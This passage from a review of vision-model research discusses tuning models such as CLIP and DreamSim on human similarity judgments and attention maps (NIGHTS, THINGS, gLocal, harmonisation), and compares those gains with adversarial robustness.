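Training on human judgments can also make a model agree more with people. Tuning DreamSim, a perceptual metric built from three web-scale and self-supervised models, on the NIGHTS judgments raised its agreement with people on the test comparisons from 90.8% to 96.2%. However, its score falls to 0.5% under adversarial attack.

Croce and colleagues tuned their own models in the same way. On NIGHTS, standard CLIP with the ConvNeXt-B encoder rose from 87.2% to 95.4% and the robust FARE version rose from 90.6% to 95.3%, so FARE lost its lead. Under attack, the tuned standard model still scored zero, but tuning raised FARE's score from 74.3% to 85.6% even though it used no attacked images. The researchers suggest that tuning makes the model depend on fewer features, and that adversarial training has already made these features robust.

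The benefits of training on NIGHTS transferred only weakly to other tests. It raised standard CLIP's BAPPS score from 68.2% to 71.2%, while adversarial training raised it to 74.0% without any human judgments. DreamSim scored 47.5% on the THINGS triplets, below untuned CLIP. When CLIP identified unsafe images by finding their nearest match in a labelled collection, tuning reduced its accuracy from 91.6% to 76.2%. The tuned model seems to have specialised in the differences that matter in NIGHTS.

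Muttenthaler and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2023 when they tuned models on THINGS. They left the network unchanged and refitted the linear probe from their 2022 study, adding a list of offsets $b$ so that each representation $x$ becomes $Wx+b$. They fitted it to a larger release of THINGS, with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people.

Fitting $W$ only to the human answers damaged the rest of the representation. In one CLIP model, only 12.2% of ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour. The triplets mostly compare broad categories, so they don't constrain how $W$ arranges similar breeds of dog. Classification from a few examples and detection of unusual images both got worse.

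The researchers' remedy, which they call the gLocal transform, adds two terms:

$$\min_{W,b}\; (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\left\lVert W - cI\right\rVert_F^2$$

$L_{\text{human}}$ is small when the new similarities predict people's choices. $L_{\text{local}}$, computed on ImageNet pictures, is small when pictures that were close together stay close together. The last term keeps $W$ near $cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries. Multiplying by $cI$ rescales all the numbers equally, which leaves cosine similarities unchanged. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance among the terms.

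With these terms, 76.3% of the pictures kept their nearest neighbour. Performance on the practical tasks was now better than the original model's, and agreement with people on four sets of similarity judgments was only slightly lower than with the simpler transform. Human judgments can therefore correct how a model arranges broad categories without spoiling its finer distinctions.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a 2025 *Nature* study by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, extended this approach from a transform to the networks themselves. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments, then used it to retrain several large vision models. The retrained models agreed better with people on both fine and broad distinctions, and performed better on out-of-distribution images. However, a model can handle unusual photographs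 well and still be vulnerable to worst-case perturbations.

### Training networks to look where people look

Harmonisation, the method that Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses another kind of human data, their ClickMe maps of the parts of a photograph that matter to people. During training, the program compares each of these maps with the network's own importance map. In simplified form, the loss is:

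$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert P_i(m) - P_i(h)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $m$ is the network's map, $h$ is the human map, and $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes. Comparing the maps at several sizes means the network doesn't have to match every click exactly. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of recognising the object and of matching the human map.

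*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that harmonisation, which trains networks on human importance maps, raised a vision transformer's match with human maps from 28.7% to 72.6% of the level at which people match one another. The best of the 84 ordinary networks had reached 38%. A large gain is unsurprising on the kind of map used in training, but harmonised networks also improved on maps from an older game called Clicktionary. The trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and human-like importance maps therefore results from the usual way of training networks, and a different loss can remove it.

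*Adversarial alignment* (2023) examines how harmonisation affects adversarial attacks. Its subtitle gives the aim as breaking the trade-off between an attack's strength and "its relevance to human perception". The paper measures how large a perturbation a network tolerates and whether successful attacks fall on the parts of the image that people use. An attack that has to alter a dog's face is less troubling than one that alters the grass behind it, because a person is more likely to notice. Among the networks tested, the more accurate ones on ImageNet tolerated larger perturbations ($\rho$ = 0.70).

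Harmonised networks tolerate somewhat larger perturbations, but adversarial training provides much more robustness. Harmonisation trains a network to be sensitive to the right parts of an image without ever exposing it to an attack. Standard CLIP, which also lacks adversarial training, is accurate on unaltered images, but attacks with a budget of only 2/255 reduce its accuracy to zero.

### One kind of likeness or several?

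Adversarial training and a transform fitted to triplets change different things. Adversarial training changes which differences between images a model ignores. A transform can only reweight the differences that the model already registers. If CLIP gives a noise image $x'$ the same representation as a photograph $x$ of a bear, so that $f(x') = f(x)$, then:

$$W f(x') + b = W f(x) + b$$

A transform $W$ learned from human judgments can make CLIP group a dolphin with a dog, as people do, but it cannot fix any case where CLIP confuses a meaningless image with a real one. With any such $W$, CLIP still classifies the noise as a bear.

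FARE's loss, by contrast, penalizes the new encoder for changing the original embeddings of clean photographs, so it can do little to move the dolphin closer to the dog. This probably explains why the THINGS score barely changed. A robust model trained from scratch, such as ΔCLIP, has no such restriction, and its score on the THINGS triplets could be quite different.

Adversarial training and training on human data do improve some of the same other kinds of human likeness. Adversarial training and tuning on NIGHTS both improve a model's judgments of how images look, and after tuning, robust and standard models match people's judgments equally often on clean pictures. Harmonisation brings a model's importance maps closer to people's, and adversarial training seems to do the same, since the robust ResNet-50 did well in the comparison by Linsley and colleagues.

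Reznik and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate robustness and human alignment as distinct properties, and these results support that view. A tuned CLIP can agree with people on 95% of comparisons and fail on all of them under attack. But a model can have both properties, as the tuned FARE model does on NIGHTS. Researchers could next fit a gLocal transform to a robust CLIP, which might combine human-like grouping of objects with resistance to attack. They would also need to test the transform under attack, because a matrix that enlarges some differences between representations can enlarge the effect of a perturbation too.
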